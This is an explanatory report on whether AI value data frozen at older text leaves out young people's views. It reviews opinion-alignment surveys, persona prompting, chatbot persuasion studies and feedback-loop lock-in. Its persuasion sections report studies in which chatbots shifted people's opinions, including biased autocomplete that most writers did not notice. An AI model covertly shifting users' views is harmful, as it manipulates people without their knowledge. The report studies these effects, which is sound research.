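Santurkar and colleagues found that the groups whose views OpenAI's models matched best differed between the base models and the versions trained with human feedback. The base model ada matched people earning under $30,000 a year (0.833) better than people earning $100,000 or more (0.807), while text-davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback, matched the higher earners better (0.708 against 0.692). OpenAI's tuned models also moved towards the views of liberal and well-educated people, groups that resemble its raters. But the tuned model from AI21 Labs behaved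 like the base models, and OpenAI keeps its production data secret, so Santurkar and colleagues don't claim that the raters caused the change. The tuned OpenAI models also matched the whole population worse than the base models did.

No large published set of ratings seems to include minors on purpose. Anthropic recruited raters for its best-known public dataset through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork, online marketplaces for paid work that accept only adults. PRISM, a 2024 academic dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with chatbots, also required participants to be at least 18. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports on ratings from 1,095 people, and its youngest age band starts at 18.

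Minors could still contribute feedback through ChatGPT. OpenAI allows users from the age of 13, so some of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks it receives must come from teenagers. Outsiders don't know how much the company uses these clicks.

Nearly everyone who was 13 to 17 at the cutoff is now old enough to work as a rater, so models could already be learning this group's views in post-training. Nobody who was under 13 can join an adults-only panel before December 2027, so models can't yet learn their views from paid ratings.

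Even if all the raters were twenty years old, they might pass on few of their opinions to a model. Choosing between two sets of instructions for fixing a bicycle reveals nothing about a rater's politics, and on sensitive subjects raters often follow the company's guidelines rather than their own views. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the published documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. All the developers aim for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but the documents often leave unclear who chose these aims. They also contain little information about how the companies select raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data.

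Chalkidis found that developers increasingly replace human ratings with feedback from another model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges answers against written principles, so there are no human raters whose age could matter. The opinions that reach the new model come from the people who wrote the principles and from the judging model's training text. If that text is old, the feedback may pass its attitudes on to the new model.

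Training on human feedback can also narrow the range of opinions a model expresses. For most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99 percent probability to a single answer. It put approval of Joe Biden above 99 percent, though no group of Americans is so uniform. A model tuned this way towards young people might always give their most common answer and leave out the views of the quarter or more of under-30s who voted Republican in the 2026 midterms.

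### Which year's opinions do models reflect?

A model's answers could resemble those of young adults and still be out of date for every age group. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), a study led from Kyoto University, compared models with three waves of the World Values Survey, from 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022. For 75 opinion questions that appeared in all three waves, the study asked models to state the percentage of people who would choose each option. The answers of both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, were closest to the latest wave.

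This result supports the idea that models keep up with opinion, but it covers only some countries. The researchers kept a country only if its alignment score was within 0.02 of the average for all countries, which removed many countries that the models represent badly. They also appear to have chosen the countries using scores from the latest wave, which could bias the comparison towards that wave.

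Liu, Kaneko and Chu suggest two possible reasons why models match recent opinion. Most human feedback comes from present-day raters, whose attitudes resemble recent opinion, and the growth of social media has produced more text from recent years than from earlier ones. If the abundance of recent text is the reason, a corpus frozen in 2022 would keep a model close to the opinions of 2022 but would not help it match later ones. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because they tested finished models.

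In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by checking whether a model gives different answers for different years when people's views have changed. They collected 408 questions that the World Values Survey or the International Social Survey Programme had asked in the same country at least twice. They paired each country's oldest answers to a question with its newest, which gave 10,360 pairs from 72 countries, with surveys from 1985 to 2022. For each pair, they gave six models two prompts, identical except for the year, that asked what percentage of people chose each option.

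One of their pairs compares answers from people in Bangladesh in 1996 and 2018 on whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern the country. The share calling it very bad fell from 70.1 to 38.9 percent, while the share calling it very good rose from 1.0 to 13.1 percent. "Very bad" was the most common answer both times, so comparing only the most common answers would have shown no change. The normalised Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers is about 0.25. They classed distances of 0.20 or more as "very strong" and distances up to 0.03 as stable.

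Models have little information about some questions in some countries, and errors there would not be evidence about the effect of time. The researchers therefore first asked for predictions without naming a year. For each model, they kept the three quarters of question-country pairs where its predictions came closest to the real answers from some year, which left 7,767 pairs.

For every pair in which opinion shifted by more than 0.03, the researchers checked which year's real answers each prediction was closer to. If a model tracks the change, its 1996 prediction should be closer to the 1996 answers and its 2018 prediction closer to the 2018 answers. Depending on the model, this happened in only 9 to 15 percent of the pairs. In 80 to 87 percent, both predictions were closer to the same year's answers.

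Both of a model's predictions were often closer to the newer answers. For GPT-5.4, the most accurate of the six models, this happened in 41 percent of shifted pairs, while both were closer to the older answers in 38 percent. So the models give roughly the same answers for a country whatever the year, and the year those answers best match varies by question.

When no year was specified, the models' predictions were closest to the newest survey in 46 to 48 percent of cases. Every question had at least two survey years, so choosing a year at random would have picked the newest one at most half the time. The models' default answers therefore don't lean strongly towards old surveys. This is compatible with the Kyoto result, since a modest lean towards recent opinion can show up in an average over 75 questions even if the predictions for many single questions are closer to an older year.

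Naming the year in the prompt improved between 20 and 44 percent of predictions and made a similar share worse, so the average gain was close to zero or slightly negative. When views had shifted very strongly, naming the older year improved the predictions of all six models on average. Naming the newer year, which is the one a developer would care about, brought little improvement at any size of shift.

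The predictions were also less accurate where opinion had changed most. Saha and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within 0.10 of the real answers. GPT-5.4 was accurate for both years in 80 percent of stable pairs but only 20 percent of those with very strong shifts. When the models predicted a change, they usually got the direction of large shifts right but underestimated their size.

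Accuracy also varied by subject. When attitudes to family and life priorities had shifted strongly, the models correctly predicted the direction of change 82 to 94 percent of the time. For democracy and social inequality, they were right about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

*ChronoCulture* compares whole countries, so it doesn't measure how well models reproduce young people's views. Its results are still relevant where national opinion changes mainly because new people reach adulthood. This cohort replacement shows up in a national survey as a difference between years, and models that give almost the same answer for every year will miss most of that difference.

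### Asking for a young person's answer

If a model's ordinary answers lean one way, a developer might ask it to answer as a person of a given age. Liu, Maturi and colleagues tried this by telling ChatGPT to suppose it came from a certain country and was in a certain age range. In eight of thirteen categories of questions, its answers came no closer to those of Americans of that age. Its answers did improve on how often people get their news from the radio, where it correctly gave higher figures for older people.

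*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) tested the method on a question where a common stereotype, that older people are lonelier, is wrong. It used a European Union survey from November and December 2022 to compare adults aged 18 to 34 with adults aged 65 and over in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. The survey asked people how often they lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated, and their answers add up to a loneliness score from 3 to 9. Young adults scored higher in all four countries, by between 0.89 points in Italy and 1.30 in Sweden.

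The researchers told three models to answer as a person of a given country and age group, and repeated each prompt 50 times in three wordings. The table shows the older group's average loneliness minus the younger group's, so a negative number means young adults are lonelier.

| Country | Survey | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | −1.00 | +0.93 | −0.23 |
| Italy | −0.89 | +1.23 | reversed |
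| Poland | −1.10 | +1.37 | reversed |
| Sweden | −1.30 | +0.03 | −0.47 |

Mistral Small 4 reversed which age group was lonelier in France, Italy and Poland under all three wordings, and showed almost no gap in Sweden. GPT-5.6 Terra made the same error in Italy and Poland. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the third model, got the order right in every country but underestimated loneliness in both age groups.

Most of the error was in the estimates for older adults. Mistral and Terra overstated older adults' loneliness by roughly 0.6 to 2.0 points, while their figures for young adults were within about half a point of the survey. So this experiment doesn't show that models fail to describe young people, although a developer who looked only at the gap between the age groups might think it does.

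It also doesn't show that old training text caused the reversal. Li and colleagues didn't vary the training data, and psychologists had found high loneliness among young adults years before the cutoff, so the correct pattern was already in print. How the question is asked seems to matter more. When the researchers asked for the distribution of scores in an age group instead of one person's answers, Terra's gap for France was −0.95, almost exactly the real one. Both Mistral and Terra came closer to the true gap in every country this way. A model can evidently produce a good estimate about a group and still give stereotyped answers when told to respond as one of its members.

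Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured the strength of such stereotypes in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). They told four models to answer as people with characteristics such as a given age, sex, education and politics, and compared the answers with real ones from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67 percent in the models' answers. Models exaggerated the influence of group membership for nearly every combination of group and question, and larger models were no better.

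Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models beat a simple table that looks up the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. On the American questions, no model did better than tie with the table. On the World Values Survey, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. A developer who already has a survey of nineteen-year-olds would therefore learn more from it than from a model told to answer as one. But such a table can't be made without a survey, and there is none of the views of people who were children at the training cutoff.

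### The human answers are old too

Almost all the human data in these comparisons end by 2022. The Pew polls stop in 2021, the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and the *ChronoCulture* pairs stop in 2022, and the loneliness survey finished a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. None of these data can be used to measure how well a model represents opinions formed since, such as views on the war in Gaza or on chatbots in schools. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) evaluates a model tuned on posts from Reddit, a site with many young users, but its test groups include nobody under 30.

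Fieldwork for the eighth wave of the World Values Survey was due to run from 2024 to 2026, but Saha and colleagues note that the data were still unreleased when they wrote in 2026. Once released, the data will allow a test on adults who were teenagers at the cutoff, but they will include hardly anybody who was under 13 then, because the survey samples adults.

Chen and colleagues' study is an exception because its data, from the American General Social Survey, run from 2016 to 2024. But it pools five waves with 14,704 respondents in total, an average of about 2,900 per wave. A wave of that size would include fewer than a hundred people aged 18 and 19, the only respondents in the 2024 wave who were minors at the cutoff.

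The Cooperative Election Study is much larger, with about 60,000 adults in its 2022 round. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) uses that round to test GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 84 political questions. It groups people by race, gender and ideology but not by age. The 2024 round came out in April 2025, so anyone could now run the comparison by age. If that round is as large, and if 18- and 19-year-olds make up their usual 3 percent or so of adults, it includes nearly 2,000 people who were 16 or 17 at the cutoff.

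### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers can't tell by testing commercial models whether post-training makes up for old pretraining text, because the models differ in both and companies keep the details secret. They would have to train models that differ in only one of the two.

Four models would be enough for the main comparison. Two would be trained on a corpus that ends in November 2022, and two on a corpus of the same size and mix of sources that runs to the end of 2026. Within each pair, one model would be post-trained with raters aged 40 and over and the other with raters aged 18 to 22. All the raters would see the same questions and instructions. The researchers would then measure the distance between each model's answers and those of 18- to 22-year-olds in a new survey. The distances below are invented to show what the result would look like if one explanation were entirely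 right.

| Training text ends | Age of raters | Distance if ratings fill the gap | Distance if only newer text does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | 40 and over | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| November 2022 | 18 to 22 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| End of 2026 | 40 and over | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| End of 2026 | 18 to 22 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

If the second row came out near 0.07, the third premise would fail for this age group, because a developer could pretrain on old text and make up for the missing recent writing with young raters. If it stayed near 0.12, young raters would not make up for that writing. If all four models came out equally close, the missing writing would not have mattered much for these questions.

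Several details would decide whether anyone should trust the result:

- The survey should take place after the training data end. GPT-4o-mini's training data run to October 2023, seven months after the Cooperative Election Study first published its 2022 answers, and Gong and colleagues warn that the model may have seen summaries of them.
- The researchers should ask each model for percentages rather than have it play one respondent at a time. Asking for percentages gave closer results in 77 percent of Gong and colleagues' 1,680 comparisons. They should also record the answers it gives when nobody mentions age, since a deployed chatbot usually doesn't know how old its user is.
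- The questions should include some on which opinion has barely moved since 2022 and some on which it has moved a lot. On stable questions the old corpus ought to do well, and if it doesn't, something else is wrong with the model.
- The comparison should include a survey of people who were 18 to 22 in about 2012. If their answers predict today's young adults as well as any of the models do, the differences come mostly from age, and the old archive already contains them.

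The survey should also include 14- to 16-year-olds, with their parents' consent, because they were all under 13 at the cutoff. No adult raters share their birth years, so the survey should test whether training with 18- to 22-year-old raters also brings a model closer to these teenagers' views. The sample would have to be large. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, a survey of 1,000 typically misses the true share by about 1.3 points, or 0.013 on the normalised scale. A survey of 100 teenagers typically misses it by about 4 points, or 0.04, which is nearly as big as the 0.05 difference in the invented table. Averaging over many questions would reduce this noise, but the result for any single question would still be unreliable.

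The newer corpus would contain a lot of AI-written text. A model trained on it might come closer to young people's answers because it learned from their writing, or because the model and the young people had both picked up opinions from the same chatbot. Training another model on the newer text after removing passages flagged by an AI detector would help a little, but detectors miss too much AI-written text to rule out the second explanation.

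Training four models at the scale of commercial ones would cost far too much for an academic group, but small models would be enough, because the experiment depends only on differences between the models. A cheaper version could start from Pythia, a set of small open models that the nonprofit research group EleutherAI trained on a corpus compiled in 2020. Researchers would only need to post-train a model twice, once with older raters and once with younger ones, and compare the results with the 2024 election study or the Yale and Harvard youth polls. This would show whether young raters can move a model with old pretraining text towards the views of today's young people, though not how much closer newer text would have brought it.

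## What is gained and lost by freezing value data at older text

Even if young raters could move a model towards young people's views, some developers would avoid them because by 2026 these raters have had years of access to chatbots. What those developers lose depends first on what they freeze.

### Text, values and procedure

A developer who freezes the text at November 2022 can still return to it with better methods. In 2030, a closer analysis of old forum arguments about whether schools may read pupils' private messages might show that the writers objected more to the secrecy than to the reading itself.

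Freezing the inferred values is stricter. The developer writes down a conclusion, such as "a school may read a pupil's messages only if it suspects a crime", and trains every later model on that sentence, so any mistake in the conclusion carries over to those models.

A developer can also freeze the procedure while the people who answer change. For example, it could adopt a fixed rule to ask a new random sample of residents aged 14 and over the same questions every two years and use the average answer.

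| What stays fixed | What can still change | Does someone born in 2010 come in? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text | How developers interpret it | No |
| The inferred values | Nothing | No |
| The procedure, applied to the current population | The answers | Yes, from 2024 |

Voting rules can stay the same for decades while the electorate turns over completely. Similarly, a developer can keep a stable, public method that nobody adjusts to get a particular result, and the result can still change.

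A fixed procedure can still exclude people. For example, "infer values from public text written before December 2022" will never include anyone whose public writing begins later. A list of questions from 2022 won't cover chatbot-written essays unless the procedure also says how to add questions. But a procedure that includes new people also includes any effects chatbots have had on their opinions, which is why some people want to freeze the text as well.

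### What a freeze leaves out

Value data frozen at older text misses, among other things, new answers to old questions, wherever young people shift public opinion as they did on marijuana. This loss is the easiest to measure because researchers can ask the same survey question again.

Other questions are new, such as whether a chatbot should tell a girl's parents what she confided to it at 14. Older writers never faced this, but they wrote about diaries, school counsellors and telephone helplines, and a developer can reason from those. The answer then depends mostly on which comparison the developer chooses, since a diary suggests that the conversation is private and a counsellor suggests a duty to report danger. People who confided in a chatbot at 14 have views on which comparison fits, but those views aren't in text written before the cutoff.

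Older text also lacks newer words and concepts. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of models on equal amounts of text. One model's text ended in September 2017, the other's ran through 2018 and 2019, and they tested both on articles from those two years. In their largest news collection, about 27 percent of the distinct words in each month's articles had never appeared in the older training text. Many of these must be names or misspellings, so the figure overstates how fast ideas change. But the older model also did badly on "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", which reflect changes in what people were willing to condemn.

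Missing vocabulary is fairly easy to fix, because a model can pick up a new word from the text it is reading. Lazaridou and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. For words that had newly become common, the older model's perplexity was about 695 at a word's first use in an article and 76 at its second, provided the first use was still within the text the model could see. A developer could therefore let a model read current news while taking its values from the archive. That works better for "Novichok", the name of a nerve agent, than for "MeToo", because explaining "MeToo" means explaining what its users think is wrong.

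The last loss is young people's part in the decision, and it would remain even if a developer guessed their views perfectly. Suppose a program could predict, from older people's posts, exactly how today's nineteen-year-olds would answer every question. The answers would be right, but no nineteen-year-old would have given them herself, and none could complain that the prediction had misjudged her. No democracy lets an accurate opinion poll replace an election. Better data about young people would not restore their part in the decision.

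### The case for freezing

Suppose a developer judges each new model by how closely its answers match users' opinions. Most users say a school should never read pupils' messages, but the model says it sometimes may. The developer can close this gap by retraining the model. The gap also closes if millions of conversations with the model persuade users to agree with it, even if nobody intends that, and the developer's measure would count this as the same success. Comparing the model's answers with text from 2019 instead prevents this, because no model can change what people wrote before it existed.

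Updating also risks counting the developer's own choices twice. A sixteen-year-old may adopt an opinion from a chatbot that got it from the company's raters and written principles. If the company then updates on a survey that includes her at 18, it treats its own opinion as independent evidence.

Relying on old text is also the more cautious choice. A developer can add newer material later, after someone has found a way to check it for AI influence, but it may be impossible to remove that influence once a model has learned from a mixture. This is a strong reason to preserve an archive of old text and keep testing models against it, but a weaker reason to use nothing else, since the archive survives even if a developer also runs surveys.

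How much force the case has depends on whether chatbots really move opinions, by how much, and for how long.

### Experiments on opinion change

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Compared with a control group, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, and three other leading models moved it by 8.6 to 10.5. When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment a month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

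Voters' views of candidates are harder to change. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment before the 2024 American election in which chatbot conversations of about six minutes shifted support by nearly 4 points out of 100. David Rand, one of the researchers, points out on AIhub that this works only on people who engage with the chatbot, which is a serious obstacle for a campaign but a much smaller one for a chatbot that a pupil already uses for homework.

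*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing moral values directly. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from total well-being. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

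The researchers scored people on both ways of thinking separately. Half the dilemmas involve a harm that brings a greater benefit, and half involve a similar harm that isn't worth it. If a person rejects the harm in a share r₁ of the worthwhile cases and r₂ of the others, the standard formulas are

$$U = r_2 - r_1, \qquad D = \frac{r_1}{1-U}$$

where U is the weight on consequences and D the weight on rules. Someone who rejects 5 of 10 worthwhile harms and 9 of 10 others has U = 0.4 and D = 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

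Each chatbot raised the score that matched its instructions. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rules and 0.98 on consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, though the gap on rules shrank by about two-fifths. Participants judged the same dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered their earlier verdicts instead of applying a new principle.

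Their second study partly answers this, because its 274 American participants then rated 11 policies that the chatbots had never mentioned, such as compulsory organ donation. People who had talked with the rule-based chatbot scored higher on rules than a control group, and that increase was associated with less willingness to vote for any of the 11 policies. The other chatbot produced no such effect. These results come from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step and needs stronger assumptions than comparing randomly assigned groups.

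Writing help can have a similar influence. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) had 2,582 people write about social issues. When an assistant suggested biased ways to finish their sentences, their text and their answers in a later survey moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and most writers didn't notice the bias. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, telling people about the bias before or after the task made no difference. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests this happens because people who write with such an assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and start judging the ones on the screen.

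Warnings about a model may work better when they link it to the reader's political opponents. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports on 2,144 Americans who discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. ChatGPT was less persuasive to those who first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals, had a model turn each view into a paragraph, and invited them to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23 percent of the time. So a post from 2026 may express a person's sincere opinion in a model's words and emphasis. A developer who collects ratings or survey answers instead of posts avoids this problem.

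Nearly all these experiments used models that were instructed to persuade or deliberately biased. The effect of ordinary use is much less certain. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models frame their answers to everyday political questions differently from one another, so people who use different chatbots get answers with somewhat different politics, though nobody asked for that. Evidence on longer exposure is scarce, but *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a trial that asked people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted even when they hadn't chosen AI support, but these were preferences about emotional support, which may tell us little about moral views.

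The main gap in the evidence is young people. The average ages in Lyu and colleagues' two studies were 32 and 40, and no published trial seems to have measured how a year of chatbot use affects a fourteen-year-old's moral opinions. Findings from adults could understate or overstate the effect on teenagers. The month-later figures suggest that adults with settled dispositions tend to return to their earlier views after a disturbance, but a teenager who hasn't yet formed a view has no earlier one to return to. On the other hand, a fourteen-year-old hears from parents, friends and teachers every day, so a few minutes with a chatbot may have little effect.

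### How a feedback loop could lock beliefs in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a model influences its users and they in turn influence the next model. Their paper, *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, uses "lock-in" for a state in which one set of ideas or values becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives fade.

Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements, forms a belief, and reports it to the AI. The AI combines the reports and broadcasts the result, and each person takes the broadcast as fresh evidence, although it already contains that person's own report. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI puts on each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person puts on the AI's. Confidence then evolves as

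$$q_{\text{AI}}' = p + (N-1)\lambda_1 q_{\text{person}}, \qquad q_{\text{person}}' = p + \lambda_2 q_{\text{AI}}$$

where p is the confidence that comes from one's own measurements and a prime marks the next step. An amount of confidence that goes from people to the AI and back returns multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. When this factor is below 1, the echo dies away and new measurements win, so beliefs approach the truth. When it is above 1, early errors compound and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people and weights of 0.1 each, the factor is exactly 1. With weights of 0.2 it is 4, and after five round trips an early hunch counts about a thousand times over.

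That threshold looks alarmingly low for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but it depends heavily on how the AI combines reports. Qiu and colleagues' formula adds up everyone's confidence, though they acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. If the AI effectively averages the reports, giving each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the factor reduces to λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The model also assumes a true answer that people can measure. For moral questions without one, "false" has no clear meaning, but the double counting would still make people more certain than their own reflection justifies.

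The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 software agents, each a copy of a small OpenAI model playing a person with an opinion from a Reddit debate forum. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their own views, and on all four topics they clustered near one extreme. Copies of one model told to consult an expert are more likely to agree than people are, so the simulation shows that the mechanism is possible but gives little evidence of how fast it would work among humans.

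The researchers' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations on a site that gave access to ChatGPT models. They measured how varied the users' moral, political and religious concepts were. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. At each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer model version, the slope of the trend decreased. When they followed the most active individual users and controlled for other influences, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

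In this model, freezing value data sets λ₁ to zero for everything people come to believe after the cutoff. The factor also becomes zero, which breaks the loop and protects the standard from the model's influence. But λ₂ doesn't change, so the public is still exposed to that influence. People go on trusting the AI, and an AI that always reflects the values of 2022 pulls them back towards those values in every conversation. If enough people rely on it, the result fits Qiu and colleagues' definition of lock-in, with the archive's values as the dominant and persistent set.

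Tracking where each piece of evidence came from is another way to weaken a feedback loop. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to give little weight to reports that merely repeat an earlier one. In simulations where AI reports came back through one to three simulated people who added nothing new, this cut average errors by about 65 to 91 percent, depending on the model and the measure. The simulations recorded the origin of every report, but young people usually can't say which of their opinions started with a chatbot. The method would need something like records of chatbot use before it could help with surveys.

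### Parents, schools and television

One argument for counting opinions that chatbots helped form is that outside influences have always shaped people's values. Children learn from parents and teachers, and the people who filled the web before 2022 had grown up with television, advertising and, more recently, social media feeds that software sorted to hold their attention. If outside influence disqualified an opinion, the archive would be as worthless as a survey of today's teenagers. On this argument, a view that a nineteen-year-old formed with a chatbot's help is as much her own as a view her father formed with a newspaper's help is his.

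The reply is right that having a cause doesn't discredit a belief. Four features might still set AI influence apart:

- Circularity. Parents shape their children, but nobody then uses the children's opinions to certify that the parents are well designed. An AI developer who updates value data does something close to that.
- Concentration. Parents disagree with one another, so their influence spreads people out. A few companies set the behaviour of the most popular chatbots, and one adjustment reaches all their users at once. *Playing with the dials of belief* adds that outsiders can barely see how providers choose these settings or what their total effect is.
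- Concealment. A child generally knows what her parents think. Most of the people who wrote with a biased autocomplete didn't notice its bias.
- Accuracy. Someone who changes her mind because a chatbot gave her a good reason has learned something. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded mainly by packing conversations with facts, and that the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

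Only circularity seems different in kind. Countries with one state broadcaster or a national curriculum have also had concentration, and advertisers have relied on concealment for a century. Circularity is a fault in how a developer uses the opinions, not in the people who hold them. A company could avoid much of it by excluding its own heavy users when it evaluates its model, or by having someone else run the survey.

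The worry about AI influence also applies to older people. A fifty-year-old who has used a chatbot daily since 2023 may hold opinions from it too, and a consistent freeze discards her recent views along with a teenager's. However, it keeps the views she published at 40. Someone who was 12 at the cutoff has no earlier adult writing to keep, so the freeze leaves their views out entirely.

### Comparing the two errors

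Both policies produce errors, and simple arithmetic shows when one error is larger than the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group missing from the archive makes up 20 percent of adults, and that 65 percent of the group holds some view, compared with 50 percent of other adults. The true average is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 65 = 53 percent. The frozen data gives 50 percent, which is 3 points too low for the population and 15 points too low for the missing group.

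Now suppose the developer updates instead, and AI influence has shifted 30 percent of the new answers by 10 points in the same direction. The updated average is off by 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. In general, with s as the missing group's share, d as its difference, c as the share of influenced answers and a as the size of the shift,

$$\text{error of freezing} = s\,d, \qquad \text{error of updating} = c\,a$$

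Freezing and updating do equally well for the population as a whole, but updating does better for the missing group. It misstates the group's view by 3 points if the influenced answers are spread evenly across all ages, and by 10 if every member of the group is influenced. Freezing misstates it by 15. A developer who cares only about the overall average has no reason to prefer either policy, but one who cares about the worst-served group should update.

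The error from freezing grows each year as the wholly missing group's share rises. In the United States, that share will reach 4 percent by the end of 2030, when the same 15-point difference would put the frozen average off by 0.6 points. In 2040, the share will be 17 percent and the error 2.6 points. The AI influence that freezing avoids may grow as well.

Of the four quantities only s is known with any confidence.

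| Quantity | What is known |
| --- | --- |
| s, share of adults missing | Birth figures give it closely |
| d, how far they differ | No data yet for adults who were under 13 at the cutoff, and it will vary by question |
| c, share of answers that AI influenced | Surveys count chatbot users, not changed opinions |
| a, size of the shift | About 9 to 12 points straight after one conversation with a leading model told to persuade, less than half of that a month later, unknown for years of ordinary use |

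A survey alone can't separate d, the difference AI didn't cause, from a, the difference it did. Suppose young adults score 15 points above their elders. If chatbots caused 10 of those points across the whole group, d is 5, and a frozen average that ignores the group is off by only 1 point. If chatbots caused none of them, the frozen average is off by 3 points. Two developers could therefore choose opposite policies based on the same poll. An experiment could narrow this down by paying randomly chosen people to give up chatbots for several months and comparing their answers with everyone else's, but it couldn't undo the influence chatbots had already had on them.

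The calculation also treats every AI-caused change as an error. Someone who thinks a person's present view is the one that counts, whatever its origin, would set a to zero, and updating would then always be the better choice.

### Models that stop at 1913 and 1918

Several groups have already trained models on text with a much earlier cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They then measured how improbable descriptions of 2,344 historical events up to 2025 were under the model. The events became more improbable from around the cutoff onwards, but a modern model showed no such rise. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, did something similar with Polish text up to 1918. His largest model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode later vocabulary than vocabulary of the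 period. Each extra bit halves the probability, so the later words were roughly nine times less likely for every byte, which is about one letter.

Older text also differs from later text in its moral views. Kocur warns that his models repeat the prejudices of their sources, including antisemitic statements, though nobody instructed them to. A developer who had frozen value data in 1918 would have kept opinions that many Poles later rejected, and would have had no later text to correct them with.

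These models also show how hard it is to keep later text out of the training data. TypewriterLM gave a few answers about events after 1913, including the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that answer to a periodical whose later volumes were included because the library catalogue dated it by the year the series began. They suspect that later social values may have leaked in as well, and say this would be hard to detect.

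Post-training is a larger potential source of modern values. Ordinary instruction data would have brought in modern attitudes, so Luo and colleagues built every training answer from the words of a passage published before 1913, plus a short list of words like "the". Few developers would do this. A developer who pretrains on text from before 2022 and then hires raters in 2026 has not frozen the values the model learns.

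The comparison is an unfair test of a four-year freeze in several ways. Most people who wrote in 2022 are still alive to be asked, but nobody who wrote in 1913 is. Books from Harvard Library make up 97.7 percent of TypewriterLM's corpus, so it leaves out most people of its time, and some apparent effects of the text's age are effects of who got published. The model is also weak. The better of its two versions at this task gave a fully correct answer about only 6.2 percent of the events before its cutoff, so its ignorance of a later idea is poor evidence that the cutoff date is to blame.

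*Mind the Gap* offers a fairer comparison, because its paired models differ only in the dates of their text. After a gap of up to two years, the older model's perplexity was 6 to 16 percent higher, depending on the collection. The difference grew with each month, though more slowly for articles on lifestyle than for those on politics and sport. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. These figures measure how well models predict words, and nobody has shown that values go out of date at the same rate. Still, they suggest that a short freeze does modest damage that grows over time.

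The 1913 models are a better guide to a permanent freeze. If a developer in 1913 had foreseen radio and decided to trust only opinions from before it, the archive would have excluded the broadcast propaganda of the 1930s, but also the civil rights movement, which reached much of its public through broadcasting. Nobody in 1913 could have known which of the coming changes to include, and a developer in 2026 can't know either.

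Kocur lists twelve small English models that may provide evidence from between these extremes. Each was trained from scratch on Wikipedia and news text up to a different year between 2011 and 2022. Giving all twelve the same survey questions would show whether answers change gradually with the cutoff year or jump after particular events. The models are about the size of the smallest GPT-2, from 2019, so many of their answers might be too erratic to use.

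## Whether minors' views should count, and how they could be collected

A developer who keeps value data current still has to choose whose opinions to collect. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 91 percent named no specific group whose values a system should follow.

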